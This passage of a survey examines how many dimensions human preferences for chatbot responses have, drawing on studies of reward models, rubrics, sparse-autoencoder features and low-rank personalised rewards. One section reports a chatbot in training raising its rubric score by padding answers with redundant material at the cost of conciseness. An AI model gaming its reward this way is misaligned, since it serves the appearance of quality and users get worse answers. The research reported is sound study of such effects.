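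Even the small difference between the correctness and helpfulness ratings may be mostly noise. HelpSteer2's raters agreed at 0.79 on both attributes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If that is the reliability of one rating, the average of three has a reliability of 0.92, and correcting the 0.943 correlation between the attributes for noise raises it to about 1.03. The correction overshoots 1 because the same people gave both scores and so made some of the same errors in each. Still, the ratings show no detectable difference between a helpful response and a correct one. The same correction raises verbosity's correlation with helpfulness only from 0.06 to 0.07, so noise does not explain why that correlation is so weak.

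Wang and colleagues attribute the rise in the correlation between correctness and helpfulness, from 0.85 to 0.94, to better chatbots. Once nearly every response is coherent, helpfulness depends more on accuracy. Averaging several raters' scores also reduces noise, which could explain part of the rise.

Wang and colleagues needed a single score to train a chatbot, so they added 0.65 times helpfulness, 0.8 times correctness and 0.45 times coherence. They gave no weight to complexity and verbosity, the two most distinct attributes. In the human ratings, this sum would correlate with helpfulness at 0.95 or more. The additional attributes did not improve predictions either. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a reward model trained only on helpfulness scored 93.0 on RewardBench, while one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4. But the benchmark may have been too easy to show a benefit. Wang, Zeng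 and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, considered it no longer relevant because the best models exceeded 95% and some answers could be guessed from formatting.

Some attributes overlap by definition. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 rated responses on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The dataset's guidelines describe helpful information as accurate, and they also define truthfulness mostly as accuracy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses similar rating instructions, defines honesty partly as confidence that matches correctness. Scores on these attributes would correlate even if the judge made no mistakes.

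*Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026) found a pattern like HelpSteer2's when a language model judged summaries of computer code. Four content criteria, including accuracy and adequacy, correlated with the overall ranking at 0.88 to 0.92, while conciseness correlated at only 0.40. Because conciseness is part of the overall ranking, it could correlate with that ranking at about 0.24 even if it were unrelated to the other four criteria, assuming all five had equal weight.

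### Eleven names in an embedding

Overlap also appears when researchers compare directions in an embedding. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) studies how preferences differ between people. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write pairs of responses meant to differ in one named concept, such as fluency or safety. For each of eleven concepts, it computed a direction by subtracting the average embedding of the "low" responses from that of the "high" ones.

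The eleven directions had an effective rank of 3.48, whereas eleven perpendicular directions of equal length would have an effective rank of 11. The five quality concepts together had an effective rank of only 1.54. The directions for safety and values were just 11 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.98). When Eldagla and colleagues needed concepts that overlapped less, they kept one of the five quality concepts and added six about style. The new set of twelve had an effective rank of 5.19.

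These figures weren't calculated from people's choices, so they don't show that people have only three or four preferences. The overlap could also come from the examples. A language model told to write an unhelpful response may also make it less fluent, which would make the directions for helpfulness and fluency look alike.

Eldagla and colleagues found that the directions depended on which language model wrote the examples. They had two models write examples of the same six concepts from identical instructions, and the two directions for each concept had an average cosine of 0.67. Creativity (0.95) and formatting (0.93) matched well and fluency less so (0.78), while repetition had a cosine of −0.25, although both models' examples of it looked correct. Chance variation between examples had a much smaller effect, since directions from two halves of the same model's examples had cosines of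 0.85 to 0.99. The two fluency directions were further apart than the safety and values directions were from each other, so names were a poor guide to which directions differed.

### Do reward models capture several attributes at once?

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built MRMBench, a benchmark that tests which attributes reward models capture. They left each reward model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings to label responses for harmlessness and for HelpSteer's five attributes. The benchmark's easier version has two labels for each attribute, and its harder version has three.

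On the easier version, the best reward model averaged 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built from the same language model. No reward model ranked near the top on all six attributes. Accuracy varied most on harmlessness, from 54.5% to 90.9%. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models have trouble capturing several attributes at once, perhaps because their training data concentrate on some and neglect others.

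Some of the other accuracies are suspiciously identical across models. Five models have exactly 90.9% on complexity, and two tie for the highest accuracy on correctness, 74.5%. The most likely explanation is that their classifiers gave every response the more common label. If so, a model could rank at the top on an attribute without capturing it, and failing to rank at the top on every attribute would mean little.

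The benchmark also tests what a reward model's embedding contains, which can be more than its score uses. For example, the embedding may record a response's length even if the score ignores it. To check that the results matter in practice, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each to train a chatbot. A reward model's accuracy on an attribute correlated at more than 0.8 with the chatbot's performance on it. But the ten reward models differed in how much training data they had and which of two language models they started from. More data probably improves results on every attribute at once, so the correlations could arise even if the attributes aren't separate.

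### Why a short list can behave like a long one

ArmoRM weights its objectives differently depending on the prompt, which makes it harder to count how many things it measures. Suppose response A scores 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness, while B scores 0.5 and 0.9. For a question about explosives, the model might give safety a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2, so A wins by 0.80 to 0.58. For two responses to a maths question with the same scores, the weights might be 0.1 and 0.9, so B wins by 0.86 to 0.45.

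No fixed pair of weights gives both results. A model with fixed weights would need a separate feature for each attribute in each kind of prompt, such as safety in answers about dangerous subjects and safety in answers about maths. With five attributes and 20 kinds of prompt, that is 100 features. A short list of attributes whose weights change with the kind of prompt can therefore make the same predictions as a much longer list with fixed weights.

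But those 100 features would not be 100 independent preferences. A table of weights with a row for each kind of prompt and a column for each of the five attributes has at most five dimensions, however many rows it has. It has fewer if some weights always move together, for example if safety gains weight only when all the others lose it. For any one prompt the weights are fixed, so the model ranks the responses along a single direction. An analyst could therefore count one dimension, five or 100 in the same model, depending on whether they consider one prompt, all prompts, or a list of features that must work with the same weights for every prompt.

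Changing the weights also has little effect if the attributes are strongly correlated. Moving all the weight from one attribute to another that correlates with it at 0.98 would reverse the order of only 6% of response pairs, compared with 48% for a correlation of 0.06. Wang and colleagues do not report how much ArmoRM's weights vary between prompts, so it is unclear how far the model behaves as if it had a longer list of distinct attributes.

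*reward-lens* (2026) offers indirect evidence that ArmoRM doesn't treat all pairs of responses the same way. It measured how far through the network's layers the difference between two responses reached half its final size. In a single-score reward model, this point was consistently about 90% of the way through. In ArmoRM, it came earlier on average and varied much more between pairs, which the paper attributes to the multiple objectives and changing weights.

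### A new list for every prompt

Newer methods have largely replaced fixed lists of attributes. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues had more than 6,400 people compare responses overall and explain each choice in a sentence or two, without scoring individual attributes. Such explanations can help train generative reward models, which write a critique of both responses before choosing one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these critiques with the human explanations and found that 20–30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique. The qualities mentioned in a critique may therefore not be the ones behind the model's choice.

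Since 2025, developers have also scored responses with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for one prompt. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the response's score is the share of the available points it earns. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) sorts the criteria for ordinary chat into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. The response's score is then a weighted average of its scores on these dimensions, as in a model with changing weights. Each dimension's weight is its share of the rubric's points, and a single rubric covers two to five dimensions.

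This does not prove that five dimensions are enough, because the same arithmetic works for any grouping of the criteria, even a random one. "Factual reliability" also means different things for different prompts, perhaps giving the right dose of a drug for one and the right date of a battle for another.

The grouping did reveal a problem that wasn't visible in the total score. As Xia and colleagues trained a small chatbot, its total rubric score kept rising while its score for communication style stalled. They then removed the part of each dimension's score that could be predicted from the dimensions earlier in their list, and found that the remainder for communication style was falling. The chatbot had been earning points by adding redundant material at the expense of conciseness. Giving each dimension equal weight raised the chatbot's average score late in training on Arena-Hard, a chat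 benchmark, from 67.4 to 72.5. So an attribute that overlaps with others can still need its own score, because training can push the part that doesn't overlap in the wrong direction.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, start from the opposite assumption, that all the criteria in a rubric are signs of one underlying quality. They treat criteria like exam questions, which differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones. If a response has quality z, the probability that it meets criterion j is

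$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big),$$

where bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty, aⱼ is how sharply it separates good responses from bad, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.

To test the model, the researchers hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. In 65.8% of pairs, the model ranked a response that met the hidden criterion above one that didn't, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests the criteria have something in common, but much of each verdict is either specific to its criterion or noise. Even so, a chatbot trained on the estimated quality met a share of criteria 1.7 percentage points higher than one trained on the summed points.

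A rubric can also have more criteria than distinct requirements. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes criteria at random during training so that a chatbot cannot rely on any one of them. But if three criteria repeat the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. The paper therefore groups similar criteria and removes them together. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also groups criteria, but awards a group's points only if the response meets all of them, so a chatbot cannot make up for failing the important criterion by meeting easy ones.

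For creative writing, *Writer-R1* (2026) drafts 15 to 20 dimensions for each prompt and merges them into 5 to 8, which need not be statistically independent. A thousand prompts would produce 5,000 to 8,000 dimensions. A handful of general labels could cover them all, but the judge would still need the specific criteria to score a response.

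## How many features of a response predict which one people choose?

A fixed list of attributes contains only qualities that somebody thought of in advance. Researchers can also start from people's choices and search for the features that predict them. Some look for axes in the embeddings of the paired responses. Others train a small network to describe each pair by a few features, then work out what the features mean.

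### Thousands of axes from pairs of responses

Luo and colleagues built their Decomposed Reward Models from pairs of responses, some judged by people and some by GPT. For each pair, they subtracted the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one:

$$z = \varphi(\text{chosen}) - \varphi(\text{rejected}).$$

They then ran PCA on these differences. PCA returns as many axes as the embedding has numbers, so they got 2,048 axes for Gemma-2B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. They would have got the same counts if everyone had chosen at random.

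Each axis can serve as a reward model that scores a response by its position along the axis. PCA doesn't determine which end is better, so each axis gives two reward models with opposite scores. Luo and colleagues tested the 100 reward models from the 50 axes with the most variance. They used the four categories of RewardBench and five qualities from Reasonable Preference Reversal, a benchmark with just over 80 pairs for each quality.

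Some axes did much better on particular qualities than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. With Gemma-2B, one axis picked the right response in 96% of the humour pairs and 80% of the user-friendliness pairs, compared with 69% and 51% for the ordinary model. Another axis was the best of the 100 on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Picking the best of 100 axes after seeing the results inflates the method's scores, but if all 100 had chosen at random, the best would have scored only about 64% on 80 pairs.

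Six axes were enough to get the top score in all nine categories with Gemma-2B, and five were enough with Llama. Nine categories could not have shown a need for more than nine axes, so these counts may not be as low as they look.

The researchers also combined the 100 models, giving more weight to those that best predicted a few example choices. With five examples per quality, the Gemma-2B combination averaged 90.0% across the five qualities, compared with 71.4% for the ordinary reward model. But 100 random directions weighted the same way averaged 84.8%, so many directions and a few examples were enough to get 72% of the gain without PCA. With Llama, the better of two random sets achieved about a third of the gain.

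Using more than 100 models brought little further improvement. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because the most meaningful axes come first. A few examples may also be too few to show which of the several thousand remaining axes would help. With only three examples, using fewer axes sometimes gave better results. Luo and colleagues did not check whether the last axes contain noise or subtle preferences.

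### Why variance is a poor guide to preference

Which response people chose has almost no effect on the axes PCA finds. PCA uses products of the coordinates of z. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of every coordinate, so the products stay the same. The choices affect only the average of z, which PCA subtracts before finding the axes. The axes therefore describe how paired responses differ, regardless of which differences people preferred.

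Luo and colleagues argue that PCA and reward-model training are approximately related, since under certain conditions the direction that a reward model learns is one of PCA's axes. Their argument assumes that the average of z is zero. When the differences in score are small, the quantity that training maximises is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln \sigma(w\cdot z)] \approx -\ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,w\cdot\mu - \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot z)^2\big],$$

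where μ is the average of z. The term with μ favours directions in which chosen responses score higher on average, and the last term penalises directions in which the scores vary a lot. Setting μ to zero removes the preference and leaves only the penalty. For weights of a fixed size, the best direction would then be the axis with the *least* variance, which PCA ranks last.

Yet the first of the 100 axes had the highest overall accuracy on both benchmarks. The most likely reason is that the embeddings came from existing reward models, whose training had already separated good responses from bad ones. The axis along which an ordinary language model's embeddings vary most might have little to do with quality.

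Suppose paired responses have a variance of 9 in topic and 0.09 in accuracy. If people ignore the topic and always choose the more accurate response, the topic axis accounts for 99% of the variance but doesn't predict which response they choose.

### Thirty-two features, about four at a time

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measurable preferences, which are features on which the paired responses differ, from expressed preferences, which are features that predict which response people chose. If both responses in every pair reflect secular values, we can't tell from the choices whether anyone would have preferred traditional ones.

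They analysed seven datasets, including these five:

- LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), a public website where visitors vote between two chatbots.
- HH-RLHF, which compares responses for helpfulness and harmlessness.
- PRISM, in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries discussed values and contentious topics with chatbots.
- Community Alignment, a study of 15,000 people in five countries.
- A Reddit dataset, in which the "chosen" comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other.

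For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the difference between two embeddings as a sum of a few features:

$$e_A - e_B \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\, d_j.$$

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and zⱼ is how much more of that feature response A has than response B. Training brings the sum close to the true difference while allowing only about four of the 32 zⱼ values to be non-zero for a typical pair. The responses in one pair might differ in their use of lists, their tone and whether the chatbot refused, with zⱼ at zero for every other feature. The network is not given people's choices, so the features it finds are measurable preferences.

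To describe each feature, the researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs of responses in which the feature was strong and asked what distinguished the responses. They had a smaller model apply the description to 300 other pairs, and kept the feature only if the model's judgements correlated significantly with the feature's values. Between 16 and 31 features per dataset passed, for a total of 160. When they compared methods, an average of 19.6 of the autoencoder's 32 features passed, but only 4.9 of the first 32 PCA axes did, probably because a PCA axis blends too many differences to have a short description.

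The researchers then used each named feature to predict choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell),$$

where ℓ is the difference in length, so that a feature gets no credit merely for making responses longer. Of the 160 features, 98 were significant predictors. A feature's frequency said little about its effect. In PRISM, a response that consisted only of "yes" was a difference in just 3% of pairs, but it lowered the predicted win rate by 32 percentage points. Failing to present both sides of an argument was a difference in 12% of pairs and had no effect.

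The features also resemble the reasons people give. Some participants in Community Alignment explained their choices, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

But 32 is a setting that Movva and colleagues chose, and they call it a judgement call. Increasing it to 128 did not improve predictions, though it raised the number of distinct, nameable features in Community Alignment from 24 to 72. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) puts a much larger autoencoder inside a reward model. It has too many features for people to interpret by hand, and one about ethical considerations is number 60,427. Because the size of the network largely determines how many features there are to name, it is more informative that predictions stop improving after a few dozen.

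### What the features miss

Movva and colleagues scored predictions by AUC, the probability that a model gives response A a higher chance of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The researchers compared the 32 features with the full embedding of 1,536 numbers and with a reward model trained on the same dataset. The last column shows the features' gain over guessing as a share of the reward model's gain.

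| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding | Reward model | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The features achieved 84% of the full embedding's gain, so compressing 1,536 numbers into 32 features lost fairly little. The full embedding achieved only 77% of the reward model's gain. About two-thirds of the features' shortfall against the reward model is therefore already present in the embedding, and drawing more features from the same embedding could not recover it.

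Movva and colleagues suggest that the reward model may predict choices better than a simple formula applied to the embedding partly because it captures whether a response is correct for its prompt. The embeddings cover only the responses, while the reward model also takes the prompt as input. Simply adding the prompt to the embedding barely helped on average. On HH-RLHF, though, adding terms for how the prompt and response combine raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. That is still far below the reward model's 0.789, perhaps because judging an answer requires knowledge that a simple formula can't supply.

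If this explanation is right, the missing third need not contain many more preferences. People may have a single preference for correct answers that no single direction in an embedding captures, because a sentence that correctly answers one question can be wrong for another. The gap would probably be wider if the researchers had not removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, from all the datasets.

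The reward model is also an imperfect standard, since an AUC of 0.766 leaves many choices unexplained. On Community Alignment, a reward model with more than twice as many parameters was hardly more accurate (68.7% versus 68.6%). The remaining choices may reflect differences between people, careless answers, or preferences that neither model detects.

### The same feature, liked and disliked

The features that predict people's choices depend heavily on where the responses came from. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to have conversations about values, but PRISM's responses came from 21 chatbots, while Community Alignment's came from a single model instructed to make them diverse. In PRISM, many features concern whether the chatbot engages with the question. People preferred substantive answers about abortion (+11 points) and disliked refusals to give any opinion on controversial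 topics (−14), but they also disliked definitive opinions (−8).

In Community Alignment, the features are more often about what the response recommends, such as luxury, community ties or places off the tourist trail. These features were hardly measurable in PRISM, so their absence from its list is not evidence that PRISM's participants didn't care about them.

People's choices can also be a misleading guide to their values. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that people may just have wanted answers to their questions, which is a simpler explanation than hostility to the environment. When someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, one response recommended renting or buying second-hand clothes for the sake of the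 planet. When someone asked how to build a website, another began with the environmental impact of web hosting. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

Movva and colleagues compared datasets directly by having a language model look for the same features in 10,000 response pairs from each. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Informal language helped on LMArena, while in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature in the comparison. A critical stance that emphasised harms was popular on Reddit and unpopular in Community Alignment.

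The datasets differ in their topics, responses and participants, so these reversals don't prove that the groups of people have opposite tastes. The same person might enjoy a joke about a film and dislike one in an answer about abortion. Whatever the cause, a developer who mixes the datasets may train a reward model that gives jokes little or no weight, just as pooled choices can hide a disagreement about bullet points. Adding features doesn't solve this problem, because the reward model has to give the same feature different weights in different contexts.

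Refusals show how much one feature can matter. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, and many of the refused requests were for toxic or sexual content. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, then retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the other questions.

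### Lists that people wrote in advance

Before researchers had tools for finding features automatically, they usually wrote a list and tested it. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used a list of 29 properties, including friendliness, length, clarity, admitting limits and the number of severe errors. GPT-4-Turbo rated about 5,200 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena on these properties. For each property, the researchers recorded only which response had more of it, then used logistic regression to predict which response people chose.

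The predictions were correct about 80% of the time for most of the 33 judges, but 32 of them were language models, so this figure is not evidence that 29 properties explain 80% of human choices. People chose the response with fewer severe errors 63% of the time when everything else was equal, while GPT-4-Turbo did so 76% of the time.

Preferences varied greatly between kinds of conversation, so Li and colleagues fitted separate weights for the 29 properties in each kind, which came to hundreds of weights. When people asked for advice, they most favoured responses that were informative, long and well formatted. For creative writing, they favoured responses that were novel, had no severe errors and followed the user's constraints.

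Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, introduced a method called PROFILE, with 13 factors. A factor's score is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D + T},$$

where C is the number of pairs in which people chose the response with more of the factor, D the number in which they chose the other, and T the number of ties. With no ties, a score of 0.6 means that the response with more of the factor won 80% of the time.

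For summaries of Reddit posts, the highest scores were for matching the original's intent (0.596) and level of formality (0.594). For answers to questions about academic life, no factor dominated, and the highest score was only 0.248, for addressing the core question. Oh and colleagues calculated each factor's score separately, so intent and formality could have nearly the same score because the same summaries matched the original on both. If so, using both factors would predict people's choices little better than using one.

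Neither list contains sustainability or off-the-beaten-path travel. Li and colleagues recommend finding properties automatically in future, partly because designing them by hand was laborious.

### Principles in plain language

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) uses a language model to propose the properties. The model reads a pair of responses and the choice someone made, then suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group, and a language model then applies each one to the whole dataset. The principles that best reproduce people's choices form a short "constitution".

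A constitution of a few principles is weak evidence that the preferences are simple, because the language model that applies it already has a good idea of what people like. GPT-4o predicted ordinary human choices about as well without a constitution as with one. The constitution helped when the researchers reversed all the choices, so that the worse response counted as the winner, raising agreement from 34% to 61% in a test with 324 pairs. The length of a constitution is therefore a better measure of how unusual a set of preferences is than of how many preferences it contains.

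Findeis and colleagues also note that different constitutions can explain the same choices equally well. By default, their method discards principles that apply to less than 10% of the data, so it would miss many rare needs. They still found a reversal like those Movva and colleagues report. People chose the response that put neutrality ahead of information in 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM, but in only 41% in Chatbot Arena.

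Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking each method's ten strongest features per dataset. When they tested each method's features together, 43 of their own 50 predicted choices significantly, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. They then put both sets into the same regression, where a feature is significant only if it improves on the prediction from all the others. Of their own features, 34 remained significant, as did 21 from Inverse Constitutional AI, so neither method's top ten was complete. Each dataset had between 8 and 13 significant features, with an average of 11.

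### Do short lists stay short when datasets are combined?

In Movva and colleagues' analysis, only two preferences appeared consistently across datasets. People preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Most of the other preferences were specific to one dataset, so the total across datasets is higher than the dozen or so features per dataset.

The total of 98 predictive features across the seven datasets is higher than the number of distinct preferences. Some features are nearly the same, such as prose instead of a list and prose instead of an outline. Others could be examples of a more general preference. PRISM has separate features for substantive answers about abortion, religion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, which could reasonably be counted as one preference for chatbots that engage with contentious topics. The total also depends on sample size, because small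 effects are easier to detect in large datasets. In Community Alignment, the largest dataset, 29 of the 31 named features were significant, compared with 13 of 23 in PRISM.

But 98 is also too low, since other datasets would make other preferences measurable. A dataset of medical conversations might add preferences about warnings, doses or when to see a doctor. None of these seven datasets was designed to measure those. The researchers also filtered out non-English conversations.

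The evidence suggests that a few broad preferences appear almost everywhere and that more specific ones become visible as the topics and responses change, so it doesn't support a short universal list. A simple reward model may still work for any one dataset, because many features can combine into a single score. Eldagla and colleagues found that one shared direction accounted for essentially all of their model's accuracy on both PRISM and Community Alignment.

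## Along how many dimensions do people differ from one another?

A reward model with a single direction gives a response the same score for everyone. To study how people differ, researchers have to estimate a direction for each person, but few people make enough choices for that. In the embeddings that several of these studies use, a direction has 4,096 weights, while the average participant in PRISM had between five and six conversations. Researchers therefore assume that each person's direction is a mixture of a few shared directions, then look for the number of shared directions that best predicts choices.

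### How a low-rank reward model works

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) borrowed this assumption from recommender systems. People's scores for responses form a table with a row for each person and a column for each response. The table has rank K if it is the product of two smaller tables, one with K weights for each person and one with K scores for each response. If people's tastes are related, K can be much smaller than the number of people.

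Nobody can list every possible response, so LoRe calculates the K scores from the embedding φ. The score that person u gives to response y is then

$$r_u(x,y) = \varphi(x,y)\cdot w_u, \qquad w_u = B\,a_u.$$

B has 4,096 rows and K columns. Each column is a basis reward function, a direction in the embedding that everyone shares. The vector a_u holds person u's K weights on these columns. Training adjusts B and everyone's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.

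Separate directions for 643 people would need 2.6 million parameters. With eight basis functions, the model needs only about 38,000, of which 32,768 are for B and 5,144 are for the people. Developers can then keep B fixed and estimate only eight numbers for each new person.

A model with K basis functions allows people to differ along K or K − 1 dimensions, depending on how it restricts each person's weights. LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so it allows K − 1. With one function, everyone has the same preferences, and with two, each person falls somewhere on a line between them. If the weights can take any value, the model allows K dimensions. Even one function can then represent opposite tastes, because one person can have a positive weight and another a negative one.

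If the weights are unrestricted, the individual basis functions are also arbitrary, because replacing B with BM and each a_u with M⁻¹a_u leaves every score unchanged for any invertible K-by-K matrix M. As with rotated factors, the data can determine the space that people's preferences span, but not a unique set of axes for it.

### Six, eight or twelve basis functions

Bose and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 basis functions on each dataset and kept the number that worked best on a validation set, but do not report those numbers. On PRISM, LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices, while a single shared reward predicted 62.5%. For 40 people who compared summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 65.6% and 60.0%. The third dataset had artificial users, each a weighted mix of ten existing reward models. When these users were most diverse, LoRe's accuracy was 93.8%, compared with 86.4% for a shared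 reward.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar method, PReF, whose weights can be negative. PReF finds its initial basis functions by applying a relative of PCA to a table of people's choices between pairs of responses. This works only if several people judge the same pair, which PRISM's participants did not do. The researchers therefore gave GPT-4o the participants' profiles and had it choose on their behalf, with 50 simulated people for each pair.

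They used six basis functions for this version of PRISM. With 40 answers per user, using more than six brought little improvement, and the eigenvalues of the table also levelled off at about six. But these six functions describe how GPT-4o's choices vary when it reads different profiles. Real people may differ in ways that their profiles don't mention, and GPT-4o may exaggerate the differences that the profiles do mention.

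For their other dataset, Shenfeld and colleagues used eight basis functions. Each of its 84 simulated users had two traits drawn from seven attributes, such as a preference for long or short answers, or for formal or informal ones. These users could therefore differ along at most seven axes, and the eighth function may have captured something they all liked. Across the two datasets, PReF's AUC was 10–15% higher than a shared reward's when it had fewer than ten answers from a new user.

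PReF also did well with real people. Twenty-eight volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, each made 15 choices, which the method used to estimate their weights. In the next 15 comparisons, they preferred a personalised response to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). This is limited evidence that individuals differ, because nobody was shown a response personalised for someone else. If most of the volunteers liked engaging answers, for example, they could have preferred the personalised responses because the method had learned that shared taste.

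PAL, an earlier method that both teams used for comparison, gives each person an ideal point in the embedding and favours responses close to it. This can represent someone who wants a medium-length answer, whereas a linear score always rewards either more length or less. The two kinds of score are closely related, since

$$-\lVert \varphi - z_u\rVert^2 = 2\,\varphi\cdot z_u - \lVert\varphi\rVert^2 - \lVert z_u\rVert^2,$$

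where z_u is person u's ideal point. The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels out. What remains is a linear score with personal weights, plus a term that is the same for everyone. PAL first passes the embedding through a small network, and one version builds each ideal point from a few shared prototypes. Shenfeld and colleagues gave it eight prototypes, while Bose and colleagues again tried between 2 and 50.

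*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) later re-tested several of these methods with a different language model and introduced a new one, VRF, which estimates how uncertain each person's weights are. VRF did best with 12 basis functions on PRISM and eight on the other two datasets. The table compares the two teams' results on PRISM, averaged over people in the training data and new people.

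| Method | Bose and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| PAL | 64.9% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 60.0% |
| VRF | – | 61.8% |

LoRe's advantage of 8.5 points disappeared in the new runs, and the best personalised method, VRF, gained only 1.7 points over a shared reward. That gain may not come from modelling each person's tastes, because VRF also changes the training rule so that uncertain scores have less influence. Lee and colleagues did not test whether a person's own weights predicted their choices better than another person's weights did.

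Basis functions can also overlap, so five of them may represent far fewer than five preferences, and making them more distinct doesn't necessarily improve predictions. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained reward models with five basis functions on Reddit data. In a conventional version, the functions' scores correlated at 0.59 and had almost equal weight for every prompt. Penalizing similarity between the functions cut the correlation to 0.01 but also lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2%, slightly below the 70.7% of a model with only one function.

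### An error that gave away the rejected response

Eldagla and colleagues found a likely reason for LoRe's success in its released code. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a Python list. When it converted these into prompts for the language model, the rejected responses kept the list's square brackets and quotation marks.

A reward model could therefore identify the rejected response without learning anyone's preferences. The held-out pairs had the same brackets, so testing on them did not reveal the error. LoRe's accuracy was about 98% with the error. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, it fell to about 59%, no better than the general reward model that supplied the embeddings.

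The error also made all the basis functions converge on the one direction that detected the brackets. A researcher who counted the distinct functions could have concluded that human preferences have a single dimension.

The correction undermines LoRe's main result about real people, that a few basis functions predict choices on PRISM much better than a shared reward does. It also casts doubt on the claim that LoRe can learn a new person's preferences from a handful of choices. Bose and colleagues had reported the same 71.0% accuracy for new people as for people in the training data, with fewer than four examples from each. Eldagla and colleagues, who corresponded with Bose and colleagues, say the error affected the published accuracies. It is unclear how, since 71% is far below 98%, and the shared reward scored only 62.5% with the same embeddings.

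The error does not affect PReF, which used separate code and data. Eldagla and colleagues did not re-run LoRe on the Reddit summaries or the artificial users, but Lee and colleagues did. LoRe kept a small advantage over a shared reward on the summaries (61.3% versus 59.5%) but did slightly worse on the most diverse artificial users (89.0% versus 90.4%).

### Separating personal taste from shared taste

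A personalised model can beat an ordinary one simply because it learns shared taste better. To separate the two, Eldagla and colleagues developed Reward Basis Decomposition, which splits each person's weights into a common part and a personal part:

$$a_u = \bar{a} + d_u, \qquad w_u = \underbrace{B\bar{a}}_{\text{shared direction}} + \underbrace{B d_u}_{\text{per-user term}}.$$

Training separately penalises large values of each of the two terms, so a person departs from the shared direction only if their choices justify it. The weights can be negative. After training, the researchers set every d_u to zero and checked how much accuracy the model lost.

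The test used 200 English-speaking participants from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 response pairs each. The reward model that supplied the embeddings predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted about 67% with anywhere from 5 to 20 basis functions, and the corrected version of LoRe predicted about 61%. LoRe reached 99.5% on its training data, so it mostly memorised individual choices.

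The per-user terms contributed nothing to the improvement. They changed held-out accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 percentage points between runs. Removing the penalty on these terms made no difference, so the penalty does not explain the lack of gain. Accuracy also did not improve for the 37 people with at least 250 pairs.

Personal weights didn't improve predictions for new people either. Eldagla and colleagues trained the model on 140 people, then estimated weights for 60 others. The shared direction alone predicted 66.6% of the new people's choices. Adding weights based on five choices lowered this to 65.4%, and weights based on 50 choices gave 66.1%.

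In an analysis of 1,029 PRISM participants, a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than the direction of someone else picked at random.

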